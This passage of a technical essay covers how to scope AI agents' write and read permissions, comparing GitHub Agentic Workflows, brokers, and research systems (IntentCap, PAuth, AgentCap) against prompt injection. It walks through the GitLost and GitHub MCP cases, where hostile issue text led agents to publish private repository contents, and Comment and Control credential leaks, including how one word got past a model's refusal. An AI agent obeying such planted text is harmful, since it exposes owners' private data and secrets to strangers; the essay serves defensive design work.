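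The first risk matters most for issue 812, because the checker can confirm where a comment goes but not whether its advice is sound. GitHub recommends monitoring and periodic review. It also logs network traffic, model requests and tool calls, which helps maintainers investigate afterward but doesn't prevent a bad comment.

The counts apply to each run separately, so if a stranger opens 100 issues, the agent may comment on all 100. The comments stay on the stranger's own issues, but the maintainers still have to clear them up, which is another reason to cap each user's runs.

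GitHub also says the design assumes that the hardware, the operating system's kernel, the container software and the firewall can be trusted, and that it excludes covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information. A flaw in the trusted parts could give the agent access that the later checks don't cover. Those checks also can't correct a mistake in handing out tokens. If an author puts a write token in the agent's container, the agent can write directly, without going through the writing job.

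### Choosing between a broker and an event credential

A broker and an event credential can both keep a reply in the right place, but they put the responsibility on different people.

| | Event credential | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform must provide | A narrow credential for each event | An ordinary token and a way to isolate it from the agent |
| Who enforces the limit | The platform | Whoever builds and configures the broker |
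| What a stolen credential exposes | With a Slack response URL, up to five messages in one conversation within 30 minutes | Everything the broker's token covers, here all 3,000 issues |
| What a bug in the check exposes | Possibly other items on the platform, for every app that uses the feature | Other items within the broker's token |
| Control over content | Whatever the platform offers | Any rule the designer can express in code |
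| When the write happens | While the agent runs | In GitHub's design, after the agent finishes |

The event credential can do less damage if it leaks, and the designer doesn't have to write the check. But the designer depends on the platform to offer such a credential, and can't fix a fault in the platform's code. A broker works with any platform that accepts a token. It can also allow a comment while forbidding an edit, or accept only certain labels, even when the platform combines all these rights in one permission.

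The two approaches also differ in what the agent can read. Gmail's message token can limit an add-on to the open email, so text in that email can't make the add-on fetch another. GitHub's writing job controls only what gets written, so the triage agent may still be able to read far more than issue 812 unless its designer restricts read access separately.

An event credential suits a short reply to somebody who has just pressed a button, especially if that person is waiting for it. The triage agent needs a broker. A broker also suits longer tasks with several kinds of write, since it can check them together before publishing any.

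In Slack, a designer can combine the two by giving the broker a response URL and no bot token. The broker's code can then filter the agent's replies and limit them to one per button press. If that code fails, the response URL's own limits still apply.

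## Tasks that need more than the trigger names

Confining a run to issue 812 works only if the task requires no writes outside that issue. Suppose a maintainer comments there, "This is a bug in our parser, please file it in the parser's repository." The event record includes issue 812 but nothing in the parser's repository. By default, GitHub's writing job can also write only to the repository where the workflow runs, so the agent can describe the bug but can't file it in the parser's repository.

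Sometimes the designer's own instructions require changes to issues other than the one that triggered the run. The starter example in GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* runs when somebody opens or reopens an issue, but its prompt tells the agent to find every open issue without a label, label it and explain the choice in a comment. The configuration sets no target, so under GitHub's current rules all labels and comments go to the issue that started the run. If three older issues have no labels when issue 812 opens, issue 812 can end up with the labels meant for all four. The agent also requests four comments, and the job rejects all of them because the default limit is one.

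Scheduled runs have no triggering item. In a January 2026 version of the post, GitHub Next runs the same prompt at 14:00 on weekdays. Apache CloudStack's copy, *Issue Triage Agent*, also runs on weekday afternoons. Neither workflow sets a target, so every label request should fail under the current rules.

Scheduled triage can work if the agent is allowed to choose which issues to label. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a workflow that sorts GitHub's own unlabelled issues several times a day without a person in the loop. On 29 May, the midday run took ten minutes and labelled two issues. After each run, the workflow publishes a table of its labels and reasons so that maintainers can correct mistakes.

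### Pressure to widen the permission

The quickest fix for a nightly run is to set `target` to `"*"` and raise the counts. If 40 issues are waiting, the run needs 40 label requests and 40 comments. A hijacked run could use these on 80 different issues anywhere in the repository, so 38 successful attacks could reach all 3,000 issues, compared with 750 attacks under the tighter counts in the earlier example. The nightly run also reads 40 strangers' issues together, and a single hostile issue is enough to hijack it.

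Users of Cursor's cloud agents, which work on code in the background, asked for similarly wider permissions in June. *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write despite GitHub App being granted Issues* (MishaTheMisha, 2026) describes a scheduled agent that audits code and should open an issue for each problem. The company had given Cursor's GitHub App permission to write issues, but the token that Cursor created for each run left that permission out, so every attempt failed. MishaTheMisha asked whether Cursor could make the issue permission an option for each repository or automation, and whether a setting could give the token all of the app's permissions.

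Cursor's token restrictions stopped the audit agent from opening an issue, which its job required, but let it push code, which it didn't need to do. In another thread, *Cursor GitHub App Does Not Have Issue View or Create Permissions*, Brian_Heise suggested letting users configure the permissions themselves. A Cursor employee replied that the company was deciding whether to add the missing permission or correct its documentation.

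Cursor staff passed on a workaround to MishaTheMisha: add a personal GitHub token with the `repo` scope to the agent's settings. That scope covers code as well as issues, generally in every repository the token's owner can reach. A user who only wanted the agent to open issues in one repository could therefore give it far more access than the app originally had. Several people in the thread called the restriction a reason not to use the product. A designer who sets a narrow default also needs to let users add specific permissions, or they will work around the default by granting broad access.

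### Naming extra targets in the configuration

When the extra destination is always the same, the designer can name it in advance. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes three settings for writing outside the current repository:

- A fixed `target-repo` sends every request to one named repository.
- An `allowed-repos` list lets the agent choose among several.
- `target-repo: "*"` lets the agent name any repository.

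For the parser bug, the maintainers can fix the parser's repository as the target and allow one new issue per run. In a similar example from GitHub, each issue opened in a component's repository leads to a new issue in a central tracker. A fixed target also suits scheduled work. A workflow in GitHub's *multi repo ops* runs every Monday and can create up to five issues in one named repository.

GitHub suggests the wildcard for workflows that route issues to different repositories according to their labels or content. In a public repository, that lets a stranger's text influence which repository receives the issue. If the maintainers have six repositories, listing those six allows the same routing and excludes all others.

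All three settings need an additional token with its own scope. GitHub's specification lets an author request an app token for named repositories or, with `["*"]`, for every repository in the app's installation. A bug in the writing job would expose the whole installation if the token covered it, even if the target were fixed. In an example that updates the documentation for Microsoft's Aspire project, GitHub limits the agent's app token to two repositories, sends every change to one of them and opens each change as a draft for a person to review.

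Permission to write to a fixed target is still a standing permission, because every run of the workflow has it. If the maintainers add the parser's repository to the ordinary triage workflow, any stranger who opens an issue may be able to influence a new issue that the agent files there. It is safer to put cross-repository filing in a separate workflow that only maintainers can start.

Fixed targets don't suit the nightly backlog, which changes every day. The filters on `"*"` match labels an issue already has, so they don't help with unlabeled issues. The maintainers could have an ordinary script add "needs-triage" to each new issue and limit the agent to issues with that label. A hijacked run could then mislabel the 40 waiting issues but not the other 2,960. The agent must not be able to add "needs-triage" itself.

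Better still, the script can start a separate run for each waiting issue and pass the issue's number to the writing job as a fixed target. Each run then has the equivalent of a triggering item, and hostile text in one issue can't affect the labels on the other 39. This adds overhead, since each of the 40 runs has to start its own set of jobs.

### Asking a person to choose or approve

A person can also supply the missing item. In GitHub's example of on-demand triage, a person starts the workflow and enters an issue number, which the configuration copies directly into `target`. The agent sees the number in its prompt but can't change where the comment goes. GitHub's workflow forms can also offer a menu of predefined options. A maintainer filing the parser bug could choose the repository from such a menu without involving the model, as users did with the file pickers described earlier.

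This works when the person knows the destination beforehand, but not when the agent discovers that issue 812 duplicates issue 40 and tries to leave a note on issue 40. The agent can then draft the note, and the broker can hold it until a maintainer approves. The approval request should come from the broker and show the actual issue number and the full text, because a hijacked agent could misdescribe its own request. The approver also needs rights over issue 40, so the stranger who opened issue 812 can't approve the note.

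GitHub's specification dismisses manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. Agentic Workflows does have a manual approval step, but it comes at the start of a run, before anyone knows what the agent will ask to write.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case against asking users to confirm every call because, it argues, people can't check a stream of technical requests and so turn on automatic approval. Of the 100 tasks in its test collection, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five, each of which the user would have to confirm. Some of those calls contain intermediate values that the user never mentioned. The paper didn't study real users, so it doesn't show how they would respond to this many requests.

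Trigger-scoped permission makes approval more practical because the broker only has to request approval for writes outside the triggering item. If 100 issues open in a week and the agent adds one comment and three labels to each, approving every write takes 400 decisions. If five of those issues are duplicates that each need a note elsewhere, approving only those notes takes five decisions.

### Deciding which source may fill each field

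IntentCap, the prototype by Zheng and colleagues introduced in the first section, tries to avoid most such questions by working out the permission from the user's request. It treats a permission as a form with separate fields and allows only one kind of source to fill each field. In the example with two PDFs and one GitHub issue, the fields work like this:

| Field | Source allowed to fill it | Value in the example |
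|---|---|---|
| Files and repository | The user's request | The two selected PDFs, and `org/proj` |
| Procedure | Workflow instructions | Extract the tables, save them, report |
| Available operation and its arguments | The tool's description | `create_issue` |
| Observed data | Files and tool results | Values from the tables |

The issue's text can combine material from several sources because it is data and doesn't extend the agent's permissions.

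To apply these rules, the software has to track where each piece of text came from. It labels text by its position, so a message from the user counts as the user's intent and a tool's response counts as observed data. Pasted text is harder to label because the user sent it but may not have written it. IntentCap doesn't let text of uncertain origin fill fields that determine what the agent may do. A user who pastes an email containing a repository name may therefore have to select the repository separately.

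Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,813 legitimate actions, and the checker accepted all of them. When they merged two of the four sources at a time, the checker accepted between 43 and 50 percent of the events it should have refused in the three pairings they report. In seven multi-step workflows they constructed, a rule language that ignored which source filled each field missed all seven violations.

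These results support keeping the sources apart, at least for recorded events that already have clear labels. They don't show how often a live agent would finish its work, or how the system would handle an attacker who tries to get text into the wrong category.

### Turning a request into operations a server can check

Sharma and colleagues put the check on the services that receive the agent's calls. They start from a weakness in OAuth, the app-access system mentioned earlier, whose scopes usually permit a kind of operation rather than a particular one. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can grant permission to make transfers, but the scope doesn't contain the amount or Bob's name.

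Narrower scopes help, but a bank that offered scopes such as "transfers up to $500" would need a huge number of them to cover every amount and recipient. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an app include exact values in its request for permission. Sharma and colleagues object that the app has to know those values in advance and that each call in a longer task needs its own permission. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the agent can't specify the amount until it looks up the balance.

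That objection is strong for payments that depend on earlier results, but weaker for the triage agent, because the platform has the issue number, 812, before the run starts. A permission request in the style of RFC 9396 could name that issue and allow one comment. GitHub would have to support such requests, but it wouldn't need a model to work out what the permission covers.

For tasks with values that depend on earlier results, the paper proposes a system called PAuth. Suppose a user writes, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles the request in five steps:

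1. The user signs the text, and the software sends it to both banks with descriptions of the available tools.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees no web pages or other outside data.
3. Conventional code extracts the part of the program that determines each call. For the payment, this part specifies the recipient, requires a balance over $1,000 and sets the amount at one quarter of the balance. The paper calls this a natural-language slice.
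4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signed record of how it obtained that value.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 to Citi and attaches Citi's record. Chase checks the signature, the condition and the calculation, then makes the payment.

If a hijacked agent asks to pay $301, or to pay John, the call doesn't match, and Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The agent can't invent a different balance because it can't forge Citi's signature. If the model's program breaks the rules of the restricted language three times in a row, the bank authorises nothing automatically.

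PAuth can't predict values that require judgement or come from an unstructured file. If the user says to email the third address in a contacts file, the mail service can't tell in advance which address that is, so it asks the user. To avoid the interruption, the agent can read the file first and offer the user a rewritten task to sign, with the address highlighted. This brings back some of the risk, because a hijacked agent could insert an attacker's address. PAuth assumes the user reads every task carefully before signing it.

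To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues assembled 100 tasks and 634 improper calls. They took most of the tasks from AgentDojo, an existing prompt injection test with simulated banking, chat, travel and office services, and added a simulated shop. They replayed each task correctly and then tried calls with a changed amount or recipient, an unrelated tool or a skipped condition. PAuth stopped all 634 improper calls and asked for approval.

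With AgentDojo's original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without an extra question. The other 29 left out details or referred to another document. After those tasks were rewritten to include the missing information, all 100 ran. The 71 percent is probably the better guide to what users would experience, since few people write requests with a permission checker in mind.

The results were the same when the authors ran the services as separate servers connected to OpenClaw. This setup tested the exchange of signed records over a network, but the services still used made-up data, and the authors wrote the improper calls themselves. They tested the check thoroughly, but they did not test whether hostile text could make a live agent bypass it or persuade a user to sign a bad task.

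Services can adopt PAuth one at a time, but those that haven't adopted it carry out calls without these checks. Each service that adopts it has to read the user's whole request, so Chase would learn about an email that the user wanted to send afterwards. For less sensitive services, the paper suggests that an organisation run a trusted proxy, which holds the OAuth token and makes the checks for the service. The proxy is another form of broker, with the same weakness if its code has a flaw.

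### Issuing a permission for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give the model less influence over the permission. People write a policy for each tool in advance, and a policy engine checks every call the agent proposes. It issues a permission only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system hasn't suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, have an acceptable source.
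- The purpose stated by the agent is on the tool's list.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The session already holds any permissions that must come first.
- The new permission wouldn't create a forbidden combination with others in the session.

In the paper's banking example, a successful request produces a signed token that allows one payment within 30 seconds. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the bank. The gateway also tracks how many uses remain and whether the system has revoked the permission. The agent can pass a permission to a sub-agent, but it can't extend the permission's scope, lifetime or number of uses.

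The agent chooses the stated purpose, so a hijacked agent can write "pay bill". The check on the recipient does more to stop an attack. The policy engine refuses the payment if the attacker's account number appears only in a document the agent read, but the payment can proceed if the number also appears in the user's request. A policy could protect the issue number for the duplicate note in the same way, so that the engine would refuse a comment on issue 40 if only the agent's search results mentioned that issue.

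An agent's trust score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent each time the engine refuses a request, so three refusals take it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to write after the second refusal, and the system suspends it after the third. Each normal call raises the score by 1 percent of its distance from 1.

The sample payment policy requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal blocks further payments, and the agent needs 79 normal calls to recover under the paper's formula. If a triage agent carried its score from one run to the next, a stranger could open an issue that provokes a few refusals and stop the agent for everyone. Keeping a separate score for each run would prevent this.

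Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with live models that read hostile text and chose their own tool calls, but the services were simulated. They took 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks from AgentDojo, and 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, another test for prompt injection. They wrote the policies from the tool and task descriptions and didn't change them during the tests.

| Test and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap | Loss on tasks without attacks |
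|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Of the three, this is the most direct evidence that checks outside the model can stop attacks while the agent works. The remaining attacks on GPT-4o either aimed only to change what the agent wrote to the user or exploited values and fields that the policy didn't cover. A broker that fixed the destination would also have trouble stopping harmful text sent there.

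The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that attacks never succeed. If one attack in a thousand worked and attempts were independent, all 949 would still fail about 39 percent of the time. The evaluation ran each test only once and used the benchmarks' existing attacks instead of new ones designed against AgentCap.

Writing policies by hand takes work, which is the main reason to let a model do it. The AgentCap paper compares its system with Progent, whose policies the agent's own model generates for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and AgentCap completed 78.4 percent. Under attack, Progent completed 59.6 percent and AgentCap 74.9 percent. Progent's policies often allowed only the values that the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. Progent also let more attacks through than AgentCap. This is a single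 comparison from AgentCap's own paper, but it suggests that generated permissions can be too narrow and still miss attacks.

### Whether the checker can contain the model

According to Zheng and colleagues, the model only proposes a permission based on the request, and ordinary code checks it. The checker can approve a narrower permission than the user gave but never a wider one. This is their reply to the obvious objection that deriving permissions from requests lets a model help decide what it can change, which the designer wanted to prevent.

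The reply works if something other than the model sets the upper limit. When a user picks `org/proj` from a menu, that selection sets the limit exactly. The model can still give the issue a bad title, but it can't file it in another repository. If the user selects two repositories, the model can put the issue in the wrong one, because the checker only blocks writes outside the limit.

Free text makes the limit harder to find. If a user writes, "File this in `org/proj`, not `org/public`," a program that only looks for a matching name would accept either destination, because both names appear in the request. IntentCap relies on a trusted component to extract the permitted destinations first. That component can be simple when the request is a form, but with ordinary prose it has to interpret the word "not", so much of the difficulty moves to the extraction step.

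The reply doesn't fit PAuth as well, because there the model translates the user's sentence into the rule. The sentence sets the limit in principle, but the server has only the model's translation of it, so the later steps enforce any mistake in that translation precisely. Sharma and colleagues argue that errors will usually cause needless questions, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an improper call by chance.

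That argument is persuasive for a garbled account number but not for a missing condition. If the model leaves out "if my balance is over $1,000", Chase will approve a payment of $225 on a balance of $900. No coincidence is needed for this payment to go through, because the recipient and the calculation are correct. Two of the authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, and the four models tested translated every task they received correctly. But most of those tasks were clear and self-contained. For expensive or irreversible actions, a user might reasonably want to see the translated conditions before signing.

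A designer can get some of the convenience of a derived permission while keeping a firm limit:

run's permission = limit set by the event or configuration ∩ permission the model proposes

For the parser bug, the configuration might allow one new issue in any of six repositories. A model could read the maintainer's comment and narrow that permission to the parser's repository. If it misread the comment, the issue might appear in one of the other five, where somebody could close it. Even if hostile text took complete control of the model, the run couldn't write to any repository outside those six.

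### When the request is the attacker's text

All three systems assume that the request is trustworthy. IntentCap assumes the attacker can't alter the user's selections, PAuth has the user review the task, and AgentCap treats the task instruction as trusted. That assumption fails if the designer passes the text of issue 812 to the agent as the user's request.

Suppose the stranger writes, "Please close issue 40." IntentCap would find the number in the message it treats as the user's. PAuth would turn the sentence into a rule allowing the agent to close issue 40. AgentCap would accept the number because it appears in the trusted task. Each check would work as designed and approve the attack, unless a separate rule limited the run to the stranger's own rights.

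The designer therefore has to decide who is making the request before any software interprets it. In automatic triage, the instruction comes from the maintainers and the issue number comes from the event record, so the stranger's text is only material for the agent to work on, like the PDFs in the other example. IntentCap's four sources don't include the event record as a separate category, but a designer could add it as a fifth and let it fill only the field for the triggering item.

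A maintainer's comment on issue 812 can extend the permission in the same way. If the maintainer writes, "File this in the parser's repository," the maintainer has chosen the destination, and the stranger's report can supply the new issue's text. But if the maintainer writes, "File this wherever she suggests," the stranger would choose the destination, so the broker should show the proposed repository to the maintainer and wait for an answer.

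## Leaks through the thread the agent may write to

Suppose the maintainers have limited the triage agent to one comment on issue 812, and every check on that limit works. The stranger who opened the issue can still read the comment. If the agent has read anything during the run that the stranger isn't allowed to see, instructions in the issue can lead the agent to include it in the comment. The limit protects the other 2,999 issues from changes, but it doesn't control what the agent reveals on issue 812.

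### GitLost

Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published a demonstration of this in July, using GitHub Agentic Workflows. Levi (2026), in *GitLost*, describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a comment. The run could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The attack went as follows:

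1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting, but one item asked about a file in a private repository.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from both the public and the private repository.
4. The agent put the contents of both files in its reply, which appeared as a public comment on the issue.

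According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used its own repositories, and the private file held only a couple of lines. A longer or more sensitive file would have leaked in the same way.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings, which give the agent read-only permission and allow one kind of write, a comment, with no `target`. Under GitHub's documented default, such a comment can go only to the triggering issue, and Levi reports that the agent's comment appeared there. The trigger-scoped permission therefore worked as intended throughout the attack but did not stop the leak. The firewall GitHub uses to restrict the agent's internet access did not stop it either, because the data left through the permitted comment.

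The attack takes slightly more than opening an issue and waiting, which is all Levi says it required, because a person or an automation must also assign the issue. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. GitHub's integrity filter can also hide a stranger's issue from the agent, although a triage workflow has to let such issues through. The demonstration is good evidence of what can happen once the agent reads a stranger's text, but not of how often such text would reach the agent.

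The attack also took some trial and error. According to Expert Insights, the model refused the request on its own but complied when one extra word made it look like part of the existing task. mcp.directory says the detection job failed to catch this, but Levi's description better fits a bypass of the model's own refusals. Levi gives no success rate.

### Whether GitLost was a misconfiguration

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma says no code fix exists. Noma proposed that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added a warning when the article appeared.

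Several developers replied on Noma's public issue that the researchers had created the problem themselves. mcp.directory quotes one who pointed out that somebody had to make a token covering the private repository and give it to the agent. A commenter on Hacker News compared this to running code from the public in an automated job that has access to secrets.

GitHub's documentation supports the critics' factual claims. According to GitHub, the agent's tools can read the current repository and all public ones by default, but they need an additional token to read any other private repository. The attack would have failed without that token, or if the workflow's author had set `allowed-repos`, which restricts what these tools can read, to `current`.

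So "no code fix" is true only in the sense that nobody can patch a model to reliably ignore hostile text. Ordinary software can still keep a private file away from a run that answers the public. Some of Noma's other recommendations take this approach, including minimal permissions and limits on public posts, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Noma also recommends sanitising user input, which would probably have done little here because the request was in ordinary English.

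On the other hand, calling this a "misconfiguration" understates how hard the mistake is to spot. If an author leaves out `allowed-repos`, it defaults to everything the token covers. GitHub also lets maintainers store a token under a special name, `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, which the software uses even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. The settings that mcp.directory reproduces don't name an extra token, so Noma's may have been stored this way. A reviewer who saw only those settings would have found a read-only agent that could post a comment.

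Some agents also have a good reason to read private material. If a company keeps its product's code private but takes bug reports in a public repository, an agent that explains crashes to customers may need to read the private code. Narrowing its token's read access, as the critics propose, would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing its job. That remedy is enough for the triage agent, which can work from public material, but the crash-explaining agent needs some control over what goes into its replies.

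More teams now face this choice. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October for every repository on github.com. The protections depend on how each workflow is configured, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

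### The GitHub MCP case of May 2025

An earlier form of the attack used GitHub's MCP server, which gives AI assistants access to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found that a malicious issue in a public repository could make a user's assistant collect information from the user's private repositories. Arora says in *Exfil through an approved tool* that the demonstration exposed relocation plans and salary information. The assistant published them in a pull request that the attacker could read.

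A rule confining the assistant to the issue would have blocked that pull request, but the assistant could have leaked the same information in a comment on the issue. GitLost is close to a test of that rule. By 2026, GitHub had taken away the agent's write token and limited its comments to the triggering issue by default, but the private text still leaked.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the 2025 leak to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. *GitInject* (2026) finds the same combination in agents that run in automated software pipelines. An agent doesn't need internet access or an email tool to send data out, because a reply to the person who opened the issue is enough.

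### The audience condition

The missing rule concerns the people who can read the reply. Everyone who can read what the run writes must already be entitled to read what the run has read. If a run has read items x₁ to xₙ and wants to write to item w, the condition is:

readers(w) ⊆ readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

The right-hand side is the set of people who may read every source. In GitLost, w was a public issue, so anyone could read it, but one of the sources was a file that only people with access to the private repository could read. The condition fails, so a system that enforced it would have refused the comment. The comment would have passed if the agent had read only public files, or if it had posted the comment on an issue in the private repository, where every reader could already see the file.

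Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the same calculation to email. Alex asks an agent to answer some unread messages. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After reading both messages, the agent can write only to {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco by itself. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have replied. The condition therefore also prevents leaks that an agent causes by being too helpful, even when there is no attacker.

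A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory suggested giving such an agent only the permissions of the user it is dealing with. That works if the user is the only reader of the reply. In GitLost, however, the account that assigned the issue triggered the run, and it may well have had access to both repositories. Limiting the run to that account's read permissions could still have let the agent read the private file. The agent must be limited to what the least privileged reader of its reply is allowed to read.

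The condition covers everything the run has read, including material that doesn't seem to appear in the reply. A model can paraphrase, translate or encode a source, so searching for copied sentences isn't a reliable test. The condition also blocks harmless comments, because a run that has read even one private file can't comment publicly afterwards. A designer can reduce this problem by using separate runs for private and public work. The crash-explaining agent could write its analysis in a private issue, and an engineer could decide which part to send to the customer.

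The engineer in that arrangement makes a deliberate exception, because people who are entitled to share information sometimes want to. Microsoft's example policy for Teams, its workplace chat service, handles exceptions like this:

1. The software looks up who belongs to the channel that will receive the message.
2. It removes everyone who may already read the message's contents.
3. If anybody remains, it asks a person whether to send the message, and warns that these people would gain access.

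The policy skips this check when the agent has read only trusted material, on the assumption that an attacker can't have prompted the message. That guards against prompt injection, but the agent could still post the sales figures in the wrong channel by mistake. Applying the check every time would catch both problems, but it would also lead to more questions.

### How far GitHub's checks go

GitHub has built part of what this condition requires. GitHub Next says that the gateway in front of the agent's tools tags data from a private repository with that repository's identity. In the underlying model, an agent may write only to a place whose label includes all the agent's tags. A public issue wouldn't have the private repository's tag, so this rule would have stopped GitLost. But according to GitHub Next, the gateway tracks these tags and doesn't yet use them to block leaks.

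In the configuration that mcp.directory reproduces, the channel for the agent's write requests accepts `*`. According to GitHub's documentation for the gateway, this entry lists the secrecy tags a write may carry. A `*` allows text from any repository and is the prescribed value when the agent may read all repositories. mcp.directory interprets it more broadly, as meaning that nothing checks the comment's contents.

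Stricter settings don't solve the problem either. According to the documentation, if the agent may read one named private repository, the author should accept writes that carry that repository's tag. This bases the permitted tags on what the agent may read, although they should depend on who can read the issue. An agent could therefore pass this check and still paste private code into a public comment.

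Outside strict mode, an author can turn off GitHub's protection against publishing private data. Microsoft and GitHub have also built experimental support for blocking such leaks in Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. This feature stops an agent that has read both untrusted and private material from posting publicly, but it doesn't yet cover every tool. For now, the dependable way to prevent leaks by the triage agent is to restrict what it can read.

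Setting `allowed-repos` to `current` may not be enough, because a public repository can contain information that the public can't see. GitHub offers optional groups of tools for reading security alerts and advisories, and the shorthand `all` enables most of these groups. If the agent's token also covers this information, a stranger could ask the triage agent about an unpatched vulnerability in the repository that contains issue 812. The default groups don't include these tools, and a triage agent has little need for them.

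### Public, private and shared channels in Slack

On GitHub the audience is often the general public, while in Slack it depends on the channel. Slack limits an agent's search results according to the type of channel in which the request was made, and the audience condition can be used to judge these limits. The table shows which search results the condition allows in each type of channel when an employee mentions an agent and the agent answers in that channel.

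| Channel | Who can read the answer | Results the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The company's regular members, and any guests in the channel | Messages from public channels, if the channel has no guests |
| Private | The members of that channel | Messages from that channel, from public channels if it has no guests, and from other places that all its members can read |
| Shared with another company | Members from both companies | Messages from that channel, and from other places that people from both companies can read |

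Guests complicate the first two rows because they can read only the channels they have been added to. A message from another public channel may be new to them, even though every regular employee could have found it.

Knowing that a channel is private also isn't enough to decide what the agent may post there. Suppose #support-leads has twelve members and #acquisition has four, both are private, and one manager belongs to both. If the manager asks a question in #support-leads, the answer must not draw on #acquisition, even though the manager can read it. The rule has to either exclude content from all other private channels or compare the channels' member lists. Excluding the content is simpler, and it blocks safe sharing only when everyone in the receiving channel also belongs to the source channel.

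An agent's searches need the tightest limit when it writes to a channel shared with another company. Results from its own company's public channels would be acceptable in an internal channel, but in a shared channel a customer or supplier would see them. The safest choice is to search only the shared channel.

The designer also has to apply the condition to anything the agent reads without an action token, such as channel histories. Searches with the manager's own token need particular care because they can return anything the manager can read, including material that the people who will see the answer may not have access to.

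A private reply, which only the engineer who asked can see, is much easier to get right because the agent may use anything that engineer can read. If the app then shows the reply to the whole channel, it should check again for the larger audience. A check at the time of writing can't prevent the audience from growing later, such as when somebody joins a private channel and reads its old messages, or when a company makes a private repository public.

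### Credentials in the agent's environment

A run may be able to read credentials as well as documents. Comment and Control, a set of findings from April 2026, showed that text from outsiders could lead coding agents in GitHub's automation service to find credentials in their own environment and publish them through GitHub. Under the audience condition, a token in the agent's environment is like a private file with very few permitted readers, so a run that can read one can't safely write to a public issue.

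A leaked credential is also worse than a leaked file, because a single permitted comment containing a repository-wide token undoes the limit on writes.

Microsoft (2026) found that attackers were already trying prompt injection against agents from several vendors in public repositories. In one case, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display but which is included in the issue's source text that the model reads. A maintainer could read the whole displayed issue before assigning an agent to it and notice nothing wrong. Microsoft advises treating agents that process untrusted GitHub text as high-risk if they also have secrets, tools for reading files or a way to communicate externally.

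Keeping credentials away from the agent is the better defence. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that in March GitHub began removing from the agent's container every environment variable that holds a secret. GitHub also scans for credentials on their way out, using a check in its MCP server that inspects tool calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). A scanner can recognise a token by its format, but the README in GitLost was ordinary prose, which has no pattern that marks it as private.

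### Why capabilities don't prevent this

Capabilities would have protected Hardy's billing file because the user had no access to the file and so could not have given the compiler any. But the compiler could still leak the billing records if it had legitimate capabilities both to read them and to write to a file the user owned. It could copy the records into the user's file while using each capability only on the object it was for, so the system would have no reason to refuse the read or the write.

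GitLost has the same structure. The agent had permission to read the private file and permission to comment on the issue, and it didn't confuse the two. The hostile text caused it to use its comment permission to leak the file's contents. A macaroon with the caveat "issue = 812" wouldn't have prevented this, because the comment would satisfy the caveat.

A capability system can still prevent the leak if the designer chooses each run's capabilities according to who can read its output. A run that may comment on a public issue should get no capability to read private files. The capability to comment contains no record of what its holder has read, so something else has to stop a run from reading private files and then commenting publicly. Microsoft's labels do this while the agent runs, and a restricted token does it before the agent starts.

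How much an agent can leak also depends on how much it may write. One comment can hold an entire README. If the triage agent could only add labels, up to three from a list of eight, a run would have 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93 possible results, including adding none. Each run could then leak about 6.5 bits, so a hijacked agent would need 20 runs to reveal a 128-bit key. If one hijack attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker would have to open about 20,000 issues. Removing free text makes the leak far too slow for most attackers, though it doesn't close it completely.

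### False advice and lost text

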